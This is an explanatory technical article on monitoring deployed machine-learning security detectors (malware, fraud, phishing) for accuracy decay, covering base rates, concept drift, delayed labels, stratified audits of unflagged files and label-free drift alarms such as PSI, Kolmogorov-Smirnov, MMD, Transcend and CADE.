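# Monitoring deployed AI security detectors for drift, probing and misuse of their explanations

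## Detectors, drift and explanations: the background

A security detector sorts items into harmful and harmless. The items may be files, emails, network connections, card payments or the prompts that people type into a chatbot. Most detectors now learn the difference from past examples, since no team of analysts could look at everything. (For scale: Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, cite Microsoft's report that it blocked 4.5 million new malware files every day in 2025.)

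After a detector is trained, new software appears, customers change their habits, and attackers look for whatever gets through. A detector that did well in testing can therefore do badly a year later without any fault in its code. Monitoring a deployed detector means noticing this decline early enough to respond. It also means watching for misuse of the explanations that many detectors attach to their verdicts, because these can help attackers as well as analysts.

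### From input to alert

When a Windows program arrives as an attachment, software first reduces the file to features, which are numbers describing it. EMBER, a public malware dataset that Saul and colleagues describe, has eight groups of features, including header fields, imported functions, counts of each byte value and text strings. A trained model then turns the features into one score for harmfulness. EMBER's model is a long series of decision trees whose outputs add up to that score. A score above the operator's chosen threshold raises an alert, and an analyst investigates it and either closes the case or acts on it.

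Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, so an operator who wants to miss fewer attacks usually has to investigate more false alarms. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* that one missed sample can bring down machines or hold data for ransom, while even a small false positive rate can lead users to ignore the warnings.

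Other detectors have the same structure but use different features and lead to different actions. An email detector uses features such as the sender's reputation, the wording and the behaviour of attachments, while a network detector uses the size, timing and destination of connections. Banks often use two thresholds. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes systems that approve low-scoring payments, block high-scoring ones and send the ambiguous ones in between to an analyst. A prompt classifier may act without an analyst. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents one in which a first probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, the refusal rate was 0.05% of queries.

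### A million files a day

A hypothetical detector scores 1,000,000 files a day. The base rate, meaning the share of items that are harmful, is 0.1%, so 1,000 of the files are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. The detector's recall is 95% and its false positive rate is 0.1%, so on an average day it flags 950 harmful files, misses 50, and flags 999 harmless ones.

Those rates are respectable. On BODMAS, a collection of dated Windows files, Saul and colleagues measured a recall of 93.6% and a false positive rate of 0.10% for a standard decision-tree detector, averaged over all months. Even so, more than half of the alerts in the million-file example are false. Stefan Axelsson warned of this effect, which he called the base-rate fallacy, in intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the warning still applies, because most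 machine-learning intrusion detectors have false positive rates of around 1%. At that rate, the example would produce 9,990 false alerts a day.

Test results hide the problem when the test data contain too many attacks. Just over half of the files that Saul and colleagues kept from BODMAS are malware, and in such a mixture more than 99% of the decision-tree detector's alerts would be correct. If the detector's two rates stayed the same but the base rate were 0.1%, about 48% would be correct. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler example, with one attack per hundred harmless items. A detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would then raise 100 false alerts for every 99 true ones.

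Now let recall in the million-file example fall to 80%, and leave everything else alone.

| Per day | Recall 95% | Recall 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful files flagged | 950 | 800 |
| Harmful files missed | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless files flagged | 999 | 999 |
| Total alerts | 1,949 | 1,799 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 48.7% | 44.5% |

Misses have quadrupled, and total alerts have dropped by less than 8%. A slightly quiet day, with 923,000 files instead of a million, would have the same effect on the total. The formula for the expected number of alerts makes the reason plain. With N items, base rate π, recall r and false positive rate f, it is

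N × [πr + (1 − π)f].

Recall affects the number of alerts only through πr, and π is tiny. If the false positive rate crept up from 0.100% to 0.115% while recall fell, the 150 extra false alerts would almost exactly offset the lost true ones. Without that offset, a sudden fall of 150 would be noticeable in perfectly steady traffic, where chance would move the daily total by only about 44. But real traffic changes at weekends, and recall can fall gradually, so the drop may be harder to see. Some systems lack even this weak signal. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a fraud detector that raises a fixed number of alerts every day, whatever happens to recall.

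A missed file raises no alert, so no analyst opens it and nobody records that the verdict was wrong. In fraud detection, the truth may emerge later through disputes, chargebacks and police inquiries. The time between a verdict and reliable knowledge of whether it was correct is called the label delay. Berruz Chungata and colleagues note that the information needed to calculate accuracy is generally lacking for malware in the field.

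Deng proves that cleverer use of the scores cannot close this gap. A bank does not yet have correct labels for the payments it approved automatically today. Every feature, score and old label it holds could be the same whether none of those payments is fraudulent or all of them are, so no calculation from that data can guarantee that today's risk is low. Deng's own method therefore relies on an assumption about how fast risk can change, which cannot be derived from the scores. The bank can still keep its evidence fresh by reviewing some transactions at random, whatever their score. *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) reports that card-fraud teams do this routinely.

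### What can drift

Each item has features x and a correct label y. The training data come from a joint distribution P(x, y), and drift is a change in that distribution after training that can make the detector less accurate. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, uses a similarly broad definition: drift has occurred if Pₜ(x, y) ≠ Pₜ₊₁(x, y) for some time t. Other authors use the word only for changes in the relation between features and label.

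- P(x) can change, so that the mix of inputs differs while an item with given features is as likely to be harmful as before. A new version of a popular compiler, for instance, alters the headers of a great many harmless programs. The usual name is covariate shift.
- P(y) can change, which means that the base rate moves, as in a wave of phishing. This is prior probability shift.
- P(y given x) can change, so that the same features carry a different meaning. A remote-support tool that mostly technicians used becomes popular with ransomware gangs. This is concept shift, or real drift.

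In practice these changes occur together. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that a change in P(y) can alter P(y given x) even if harmful and harmless items each look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, P(y given x) = P(x given y) × P(y) / P(x), so when harmful files become more common, a borderline file is more likely to be harmful than before.

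Covariate shift can also do more damage than its other name, virtual drift, suggests. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) applies that name to changes in the inputs that leave the correct boundary between the classes unchanged. But a trained detector only approximates that boundary, and the approximation is likely to be worst in regions with few training examples, where the new inputs may well fall.

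A change in base rate can completely hide a loss of recall. Suppose recall in the million-file example has fallen to 80% and attackers now send 1,188 harmful files a day instead of 1,000. The daily alert total is back at 1,949, but the detector now misses 238 harmful files a day.

### Opponents who react

Attackers change their methods because detectors catch them. Models of weather and sales also drift, but the weather does not respond to forecasts. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a work on detecting network attacks, says that the tactics security teams track change in response to detection, and adds that new legitimate behaviour keeps appearing on the network at the same time.

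Malware authors rewrite their programs to add functions as well as to evade detectors, as Berruz Chungata and colleagues observe, so a fall in accuracy does not prove that somebody has studied the detector. Direction distinguishes deliberate evasion from ordinary drift, which may push scores up or down. An opponent who can see results keeps the changes that lower the score and discards the rest. Saul and colleagues cite a finding that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, review the results and modify the code until nothing detects it.

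The resulting change in the data can be very small. In the million-file example, the fall from 95% to 80% recall amounts to 150 more missed files, or 0.015% of a day's input. Research has often left such opponents out. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged that more than half dealt inadequately, at least in part, with attacks on the learning system itself.

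Attackers can probe, evade or poison a detector. Probing means sending it inputs to learn how it decides. Evasion means changing a harmful item so that the detector passes it. Poisoning means placing crafted items in the data the operator uses to train or retrain the detector.

Probing, evasion and poisoning each require a different kind of access. Probing requires only what NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls query access, which means the attacker can submit inputs and receive labels or scores. With enough of these responses, the attacker can train a surrogate model that imitates the detector's outputs, which is one form of model extraction. Evasion requires control over the item submitted to the detector. Poisoning requires control over some of the training data. The usual remedy for drift gives attackers some of this control, because it involves labelling recent samples and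 retraining on them, and attackers wrote some of those samples.

### Kinds of explanation

A score tells an analyst that a file is suspicious and gives no reason. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in security, distinguish explanations by feature importance, by example inputs and by surrogate model. A toy detector is enough to show how they differ. It uses three features: whether the file is packed (compressed so that its code is hard to read), how many of ten sensitive system functions it imports, and whether it has a valid publisher's signature. The score is

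0.20 + 0.30 × packed + 0.05 × imports − 0.20 × signed,

and the threshold is 0.80. A packed, unsigned file with eight sensitive imports scores 0.90 and raises an alert.

An attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to that score. SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, has an additive form:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M.

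Here f(x) is the score, φ₀ is the base value, which is the average score when one knows none of the item's features, and the other terms are the contributions of the M features. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose that 10% of all files are packed, that the average file has two sensitive imports, and that 70% have a signature. The base value is then 0.19, and the explanation of the alert reads

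0.19 (base) + 0.27 (packed) + 0.30 (imports) + 0.14 (no signature) = 0.90.

The missing signature counts against the file because most files have one, so the contributions depend on the comparison population as well as the file. If half of all files were packed, the base value would be 0.31 and packing would contribute only 0.15, but the score would still be 0.90.

Most detectors are not linear, so the effect of learning one feature's value depends on which others are already known. To account for this, SHAP adds the features in every possible order (six orders for three features), records how much the expected score changes when each feature is added, and averages those changes for each feature. Lundberg and Lee show that only this method meets three conditions together: the contributions add up to the score, an absent input receives zero, and a feature whose effect in the model grows never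 receives a smaller number.

The guarantee covers only the exact values, which are slow to compute because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature. Common approximations treat the features as independent, but malware features often depend on each other. Packing, for example, can hide a program's imports. The sum is correct even when the verdict is wrong, because SHAP explains the detector's score without using the file's true label.

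A counterfactual explanation shows a similar input that would have received a different verdict. In the toy detector, for example, the same file with a valid signature would have scored 0.70 and passed. A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, trained to imitate the detector so that people can read it as an explanation. It can describe the detector's behaviour over many inputs, whereas an attribution describes one verdict. An attacker obtains the same sort of model by model extraction.

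Language models have made another kind of explanation common, the written rationale. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a classifier that takes a developer's policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning and then gives a decision. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the model returns its reasoning and decision in separate channels so that staff can audit why it made the decision. A written rationale is easier to read than a list of feature contributions, but no constraint like SHAP's additivity ties it to the decision.

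### Who reads them

Analysts are the obvious readers of a detector's explanations. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* describes an AI agent that records its verdict on an alert, with its reasoning in words and graphs and the evidence it used. Such help is appealing where most cases are routine, and Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of the emails that users report as suspicious turn out to be harmless. It is less certain how much explanations help analysts in practice, since Nadeem and colleagues found user studies in only 14% of the cases they surveyed.

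Explanations reach people other than the analyst. Microsoft also sends an explanation of the verdict to the person who submitted the message. Reports on card-fraud cases go to senior management, police and legal teams, according to Shuster and colleagues, and auditors may want the reasons behind a sample of past decisions. People affected by a verdict, such as a cardholder whose payment the bank blocked or a publisher whose harmless program set off an alarm, also have some claim to a reason. Nadeem and colleagues cite the "right to explanation" in European data-protection law as one obstacle to deploying opaque models.

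According to the same survey, adversaries also read explanations and use them in much the same way as legitimate users, but with the opposite intent. An operator therefore has two problems to monitor. First, a detector can miss 150 more harmful files a day while its alert count barely changes. Second, an explanation that a file would have passed with a valid signature is as useful to a malware author as to an honest publisher. A malware author who has found a way to falsify the explanation may instead mislead the analyst.

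## Measuring how accuracy decays after release

Researchers usually measure how fast a detector loses recall by training it on older files and testing it on newer ones. They use dated files whose labels have had time to settle. Operators want the same measurement for a detector that is running today, but their labels are much worse.

### Why random splits flatter a detector

Ten-fold cross-validation, the standard way to test a classifier, ignores dates. A researcher shuffles the whole collection, splits it into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and shuffling puts a few members of nearly every family into the training data. Recognising close relatives of the training files then raises the detector's score, even though some of those families would not yet have existed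 when a real operator trained it.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) measured how much accuracy Android malware detectors lose on apps newer than their training data. It used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016 and scored detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of alerts that are true. Drebin scored 0.91 in cross-validation but 0.58 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. Another detector, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. An extended edition, *TESSERACT* (2024), repeated the comparison on apps from 2014 to 2018, and Drebin's score fell from 0.85 to 0.47.

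A time-ordered test has to follow these rules:

- Every training file is older than every test file. (Earlier authors had already asked for this one.)
- Within each test period, the harmless and harmful files come from the same dates. If the malware is older than the harmless software, a detector can score well by telling old programs from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test matches the share in real use. For Android, Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10%, after finding estimates between 6% and 18.8%.

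Breaking the last rule can hide decay completely. MaMaDroid scored 0.32 on a test with 10% malware, but 0.96 when both the training and test data were 90% malware, even though the dates were still in the right order.

The tester then cuts the test data into periods, often months, and scores each one separately. To compare detectors by a single number, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed the area under time, or AUT. For a score f measured in N successive periods, it is

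AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1.

AUT averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring months, then averages the results. If a detector's recall over five months is 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the pairs average 0.94, 0.915, 0.875 and 0.825, so the AUT is 0.889. A detector with a recall of 0.889 in every month would have the same AUT, but would clearly be the better choice for a sixth month. AUT is therefore useful for ranking detectors over a fixed period, but it has to be reported with the monthly scores.

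Cross-validation and early results may not show which detector will do better over time. Drebin and a deep-learning detector performed about equally in cross-validation, and Drebin did better in the first few months of time-ordered testing. Over the full 24 months, however, the deep-learning detector had the higher AUT for F1, 0.64 against 0.58.

Measuring decay requires trustworthy dates. A Windows program's header includes a compile time, but it may be false. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, compared compile times with first-seen dates for 2.9 million files and found large disagreements about as often in harmless programs as in malware. Some build systems, for instance, replace the compile time with a fixed marker so that the same source code always produces an identical file. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using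 Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, dropped about 10% of their samples because the compile time conflicted with the date VirusTotal first received the file.

VirusTotal's date is the better choice, but it shows only that the file existed by then. Raff and Kapoor cite older work in which other antivirus vendors saw a sample up to 100 days before VirusTotal did. *EXE-Bench* (2026) reports that 45% of the samples in one dated Windows collection reached VirusTotal only after the collection was supposedly complete. Late dates probably make decay look milder than it is, because they move old, familiar files into later test months.

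### Published decay curves

Saul and colleagues trained a decision-tree detector on the September 2019 files in BODMAS and tested it on each of the next twelve months. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model on a year of files in six formats, including Windows, Android and PDF, and tested it on the following twelve weeks. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. *AsmRAG* (2026) proposes a detector, but the table gives the results for its EMBER baseline.

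| Source | Training data | Starting score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saul and colleagues | September 2019 | F1 0.975 | F1 0.91 after a year |
| Joyce and colleagues | September 2023 to September 2024 | none given | Recall 94.5% at a 1% false positive rate, over weeks 1–12 |
| *AsmRAG* | Before the test period | F1 0.948 (June–September 2023) | F1 0.905 (June–December 2024) |
| Haque and colleagues | 2013–2014 | F1 0.975 | F1 0.595 (2016–2017), 0.472 (2018–2025) |

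These results do not establish a general rate of decay. The BODMAS detector held up for about eight months and then declined steeply, so a check after six months would have found little wrong. The twelve weeks of EMBER2024 could fall entirely within a similar stable period. Haque and colleagues tested up to eleven years ahead, and their averages combine very different results from year to year (the standard deviation is about 28 points). On an older Android collection, the same type of model started at 0.86 and averaged 0.68 three to six years after its training year, a much gentler decline.

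The starting score in *LAMDA* is also a little too high. Haque and colleagues measured it on files from December 2013 and December 2014 and trained on the other months of both years, so the training data for classifying the December 2013 files included most of 2014.

An operator also cannot expect these F1 scores on live traffic, where malware is much rarer than in BODMAS, EMBER2024 or *LAMDA*. If only 0.1% of files were malware, the BODMAS detector's average F1 would fall from 0.966 to about 0.64, even with the same recall and false positive rate. Recall is less affected by how rare malware is, but the EMBER2024 recall figure assumes a threshold that gives exactly 1% false positives on the test files, and Joyce and colleagues needed the labels to find that threshold.

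A falling curve might also mean that later files are harder for any detector. To account for this, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, compared a detector that was never updated with one retrained at every step on all the new labels. On Windows files from 2017 and 2018, the detector without updates had an average recall of 56.6% at a 1% false positive rate, while the retrained one had 86.7%. On Android apps, over ten quarters to mid-2022, the figures were 71.9% and 83.1%. The gap between the two detectors is a cleaner measure of decay than either score alone, but part of the Windows gap may be an artefact because the data combine two releases with different sampling methods.

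Detectors trained on recent data still decay. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three detectors of machine-generated domain names, which malware uses to find the servers that control it. Models trained on 2023 data began with low error rates but degraded rapidly within one or two years.

### New families, changed families and changed harmless software

A loss of recall can come from families that did not exist at training time or from old families whose code has changed. If a share q of this month's malware belongs to new families, then

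miss rate = q × m_new + (1 − q) × m_old,

where m_new and m_old are the shares of new-family and old-family files that the detector misses. Saul and colleagues give the ingredients for BODMAS. The bottom row of this table follows from the formula.

| | October 2019 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Malware from new families | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| Missed, new families | 50.3% | 27.0% |
| Missed, families in the training data | 3.6% | 15.3% |
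| Missed overall | 5.2% | 17.1% |

Old families account for about 80% of the overall increase in the miss rate. The detector did worse on new families in both months, but most malware still belonged to old families, and the miss rate on those had quadrupled. An operator who watched only for new families would have overlooked most of the increase.

Joyce and colleagues found the opposite pattern over their twelve weeks. The detector handled new versions of known families but did worse on 75 new families. Both results can be true if old families take months to drift far enough to affect detection, and in BODMAS the miss rate for old families stayed below 5% for the first nine months. The size of the new-family effect in EMBER2024 is harder to judge. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision at every level of recall, fell from 0.997 on the full test to 0.899 on the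 new-family test. But the new-family test had 2,709 malicious files and 303,000 harmless ones, whereas the full test had equal numbers of each, and rarer malware lowers this score even if the detector is unchanged.

Changes in harmless software would raise the false positive rate, but there is little published evidence of this. In *LAMDA*, the rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3% while recall fell from 98% to 36%. Kalný and colleagues describe an earlier Android study by Chow and others, which compared an ageing model with models trained on some of the later data and traced their disagreements to particular files. It found that harmless apps had very little effect. This may not hold everywhere, because a company that installs a new remote-management tool on every laptop can have a week of false alarms that would not appear in any public dataset.

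### Late labels and wrong labels

Berruz Chungata and colleagues consider measured performance a more reliable sign of drift than changes in the data, but measuring it requires labels, which come late in a live system and are sometimes wrong.

Antivirus verdicts take time to settle. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their collection in December 2016 partly because earlier work had found that verdicts become stable after about a year. Joyce and colleagues collected VirusTotal's verdicts within a day of a file's first submission and again at least 90 days later, and made sure that every apparently harmless file had a fresh scan after at least 30 days. An operator who waits 90 days for labels has a recall curve that always ends three months ago. In BODMAS, the miss rate for old families jumped from 4.8% in June 2020 to 11.1% in July. With that delay, the operator would have heard about July in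 October. (Alarms that need no labels can cover some of this gap.)

Using the early verdicts instead makes a detector look better than it is. *EMBER2024* includes 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged later. Joyce and colleagues' own detectors also did poorly on these files, so the early labels tend to be wrong about the same files that the detector gets wrong. Suppose recall in the million-file example has fallen to 80%, with 800 harmful files flagged and 200 missed. If the early labels mark all 800 flagged files as harmful but only 100 of the 200 missed files, measured recall is 800/900, or 89%.

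Researchers avoid some of this trouble by leaving out doubtful files, though a deployed detector has to score those too. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no antivirus product flagged it and as malware if at least four did. They discarded the rest, about 13% of the apps in their source.

The worst distortion comes from checking only what the detector flagged, since misses raise no alerts. If a fraction c of them come to light in some other way, such as through a customer complaint or an infected machine, the recall that the records imply is

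r / [r + c(1 − r)].

When c is 10%, a true recall of 95% appears as 99.5% and a true recall of 80% appears as 97.6%, so a 15-point fall appears as a fall of about 2 points.

### Auditing the files that passed

The direct remedy is to have analysts thoroughly examine a random sample of unflagged files, but misses are very rare. In the million-file example, the detector passes about 998,000 files a day, including 50 harmful ones before the decay and 200 after. A random sample of 5,000 passed files should contain about 0.25 misses before the decay and 1 after.

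Those expectations are too close together for the audit to distinguish them reliably. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, the audit has a 78% chance of finding no misses when recall is 95% and a 37% chance when recall is 80%. Finding no misses is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 600 misses a day. To distinguish the two recall levels with both error rates below 5%, the operator would have to audit about 60,000 files and treat seven or more misses as a sign of decay. Auditing 5,000 files a day for twelve days would also work, provided recall did not change during that time.

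A better plan is to audit more heavily where misses are more likely. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged files score just below the threshold and include 80% of the misses. The operator devotes half of the audit to those files and half to the rest.

| | Files | Audited | Weight | Misses before decay (expected in audit) | Misses after decay (expected in audit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 20,000 | 2,500 | 8 | 40 (5) | 160 (20) |
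| All other unflagged files | 978,000 | 2,500 | 391 | 10 (0.03) | 40 (0.10) |

The weight is the number of files that each audited file stands for. If group h contains Nₕ files, and analysts audit nₕ of them and find mₕ misses, the estimated total number of misses is

M̂ = Σ (Nₕ/nₕ) × mₕ,

and recall is roughly F/(F + M̂), where F is the number of true alerts. Without the weights, the operator would badly overstate the miss rate, having deliberately looked in the worst place. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

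M̂ ± 1.96 × √[Σ Nₕ² (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) p̂ₕ(1 − p̂ₕ)/(nₕ − 1)], with p̂ₕ = mₕ/nₕ.

If the analysts find 5 misses near the threshold and none elsewhere, the estimate is 40 ± 33. If they find 20 and none elsewhere, it is 160 ± 65. These ranges do not overlap. The formula is rough for such small counts, but the exact Poisson limits for the near-threshold group (13 to 93, and 98 to 247) do not overlap either. So auditing 5,000 files is now enough to detect the change. After the decay, the estimate of the total also has a smaller standard error, about 129 misses compared with 200 for a plain random audit of the same size.

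However, the interval is much too narrow to cover the uncertainty about all the misses. When analysts find no misses in a sample of 2,500 from the large group, the formula gives that group an uncertainty of zero, even though the result is compatible with nearly 1,200 misses there. Finding one miss raises the estimate by 391. A single wrong label has the same effect, so any apparent miss from the large group deserves a second opinion before anyone acts on it.

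The audit also depends on the misses being near the threshold. Saul and colleagues describe a malicious file from a family that first appeared four months after training. The detector scored it 0.36, and the threshold was 0.983. If all 150 additional daily misses were confident errors like this, the near-threshold group would still contain 40 misses, and the analysts would still expect to find 5. In the large group, the expected number found would rise from 0.03 to 0.41, so they would find none there about two times in three.

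Leaving the large group out of the audit would be even worse. Minnei and colleagues compare several ways of choosing files for retraining, some of which select only the files the detector is least certain about. That can be a sensible way to spend a labelling budget on training, but files that the detector misclassifies with high confidence then have no chance of being selected. Weighting cannot correct for this, so an operator cannot estimate recall from those labels alone.

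A second detector that uses different evidence can help find confident errors. The file that scored 0.36 triggered several of Saul and colleagues' rules about program behaviour because it acted like malware from older families. An operator with both kinds of detector could put the files on which they disagree into a separate group and audit that group heavily. Malware that both detectors confidently pass stays in the large group, where finding it takes a bigger random sample.

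## Drift alarms that need no labels

Confirmed labels can take months to arrive. An alarm that compares today's inputs or scores with earlier ones needs no labels, so it can go off the next morning. But it shows only that something has changed, and many changes in a day's traffic don't harm the detector's performance.

### From reference window to alarm

Most of these alarms follow the same steps:

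1. Choose a reference window, a period whose data stand for normal traffic. It can be fixed (the detector's first month in service, say) or rolling (always the previous day or week).
2. Choose what to compare: the input features, the detector's scores, or its internal representations, which are the numbers a neural network computes between input and score.
3. Compute a distance between the reference values and the new ones.
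4. Set a threshold, preferably from how much the distance varied while audits showed that the detector was working well.
5. Raise an alarm when the distance passes the threshold.

The choice in step 2 decides which changes count. A new compiler version may alter a header field in half of all programs, and an alarm on the features will go off even if the detector gives that field no weight. An alarm on the scores ignores such a change, but it can also miss two changes that push scores in opposite directions. Internal representations fall somewhere in between. (Attributions are another option.)

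### Three distances

The population stability index, or PSI, is a standard measure in credit scoring. The operator sorts the scores into bins and computes

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the share of items in bin i during the reference window and aᵢ is the share today. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift. These cut-offs are conventions, and they take no account of how many items the operator has counted.

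Suppose the detector in the million-file example raises an alert at scores above 0.80. One day, an update to a popular office program moves 200,000 harmless files from the lowest bin to the next. On another day, only recall changes, falling from 95% to 80% as 150 harmful files drop from the top bin to the one below.

| Score | Reference | After the update | PSI term | After the fall in recall | PSI term |
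|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 850,000 | 650,000 | 0.054 | 850,000 | 0 |
| 0.20–0.40 | 90,000 | 290,000 | 0.234 | 90,000 | 0 |
| 0.40–0.60 | 38,051 | 38,051 | 0 | 38,051 | 0 |
| 0.60–0.80 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,150 | 0.000001 |
| Above 0.80 | 1,949 | 1,949 | 0 | 1,799 | 0.000012 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.288 | 1,000,000 | 0.000013 |

The largest term, for example, is (0.29 − 0.09) × ln(0.29/0.09) = 0.20 × 1.17 = 0.234. The update caused no errors, yet its PSI counts as a major shift. The fall in recall gives a PSI about 22,000 times smaller. Chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.000008 between two days with the same underlying distribution.

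The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic needs no bins. If F(x) is the share of items with a value of x or less, the statistic is the largest gap between the two windows:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|, taken over all x.

Here D is about 0.20 after the update and at most 0.00015 after the fall in recall. With a million items in each window, any D above about 0.0019 is significant in the usual 5% test. Even with windows this large, the test would miss the lost detections, and the ordinary difference between a Tuesday and a Saturday would probably trigger it.

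D describes one variable at a time. Kalný and colleagues average it over all features to measure how far a whole window has shifted. But this average misses changes in how features combine. For example, if packed files and signed files each stay as common as before, but most packed files are now signed, D is zero for both features.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole feature vectors and can detect that change. It uses a kernel, a function that equals 1 for two identical items and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. Berruz Chungata and colleagues use k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between pairs. For n reference items x and m new items y, the standard unbiased estimate is

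MMD² = [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(nm)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the first two sums leave out pairs of an item with itself. If both windows come from the same distribution, a pair taken across the windows is as similar on average as a pair from within one of them, and the estimate is close to zero.

A permutation test sets the threshold. The operator pools the two windows, splits the pool at random many times and recomputes MMD² for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits whose MMD² is at least as large as that of the original windows. A million files form about 500 billion pairs to compare, so an operator would normally run the test on a sample.

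### Keeping false alarms down

The office update is a typical false alarm because the change is large but harmless. An operator can avoid some false alarms by comparing each Saturday's data with data from earlier Saturdays, and can quickly explain others by checking a list of recent software releases.

Testing each feature separately creates many more false alarms. Minnei and colleagues work with 2,381 features per Windows file. An operator who tested each of them daily at the 5% level would expect about 119 false alarms on a day when nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a feature would need a p-value below 0.000021. This keeps the chance of any false alarm that day to 5% at most, but modest drift in a few features may then go unnoticed. It also makes a permutation test slow, because reaching so small a p-value takes nearly 48,000 random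 splits. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the features it flags.

A single test repeated daily at the 5% level also gives about 18 false alarms a year. Waiting for two consecutive days over the threshold would cut that to about one if the days were independent, but an update that shifts traffic on Monday will still be shifting it on Tuesday. It is safer to replay the alarm over a year of past traffic and choose a threshold that would have produced a tolerable number of alarms.

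### Scoring items one at a time

A distance between two windows does not show which files changed. The older methods Transcend (2017) and CADE (2021) score each item separately, and researchers still use both as baselines.

Transcend uses conformal evaluation, which measures how unusual an item is for the class the detector assigned it, using a measure such as closeness to the boundary between the classes. The item's p-value for a class is the share of that class's known members that are at least as unusual as the item. Its credibility is the p-value for the predicted class, and its confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class.

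Suppose the detector labels a file harmless. Of 1,000 known harmless files, 12 are at least as unusual as this one, so its credibility is 0.012. Of 1,000 known malicious files, 4 are at least as unusual, so its confidence is 1 − 0.004 = 0.996. The file fits neither class well, and an analyst should look at it. The result depends heavily on how unusualness is measured. If it is measured by closeness to the decision boundary, a new kind of malware that lands deep on the harmless side looks like a typical harmless file.

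According to *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026), Transcend has two settings: the performance the operator wants and the share of items analysts are willing to inspect. Its successor, Transcendent, quarantines doubtful items until an expert can analyse them. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) reports that Transcendent outperformed rival methods on five years of malware.

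At scale, quarantine can set aside more files than people can review. When nothing has drifted, p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so a credibility cut-off of 0.01 sets aside about 1% of traffic, or 10,000 files a day in the million-file example. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an average company can review 80 samples a day by hand. Staying within 80 would require a cut-off of 0.00008, and measuring so small a share takes at least 12,500 reference files. It takes less work to track the share of files with credibility below 0.01 without quarantining them. That share should be near 1% on a normal day, so a lasting rise is a sign of drift.

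CADE measures distance instead. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each item to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Their contrastive training places items of the same class close together and items of different classes far apart. For each class, CADE finds the centre of the training items and their median distance d̃ from it. A new item at distance d from the centre scores

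A = |d − d̃| / MAD.

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a training item's distance and d̃. CADE multiplies it by a constant. If d̃ is 1.0 and the scaled MAD is 0.2, a file at distance 2.4 scores 7. CADE keeps the lowest score over all classes, so an item counts as drifting only if it is far from every class.

Yang and colleagues describe their CADE code as a tool for one kind of drift, the appearance of previously unseen families. That leaves out changes in old families, which caused most of the extra misses in BODMAS. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) also objects that CADE's autoencoder is separate from the classifier, so it does not account for what the classifier relies on.

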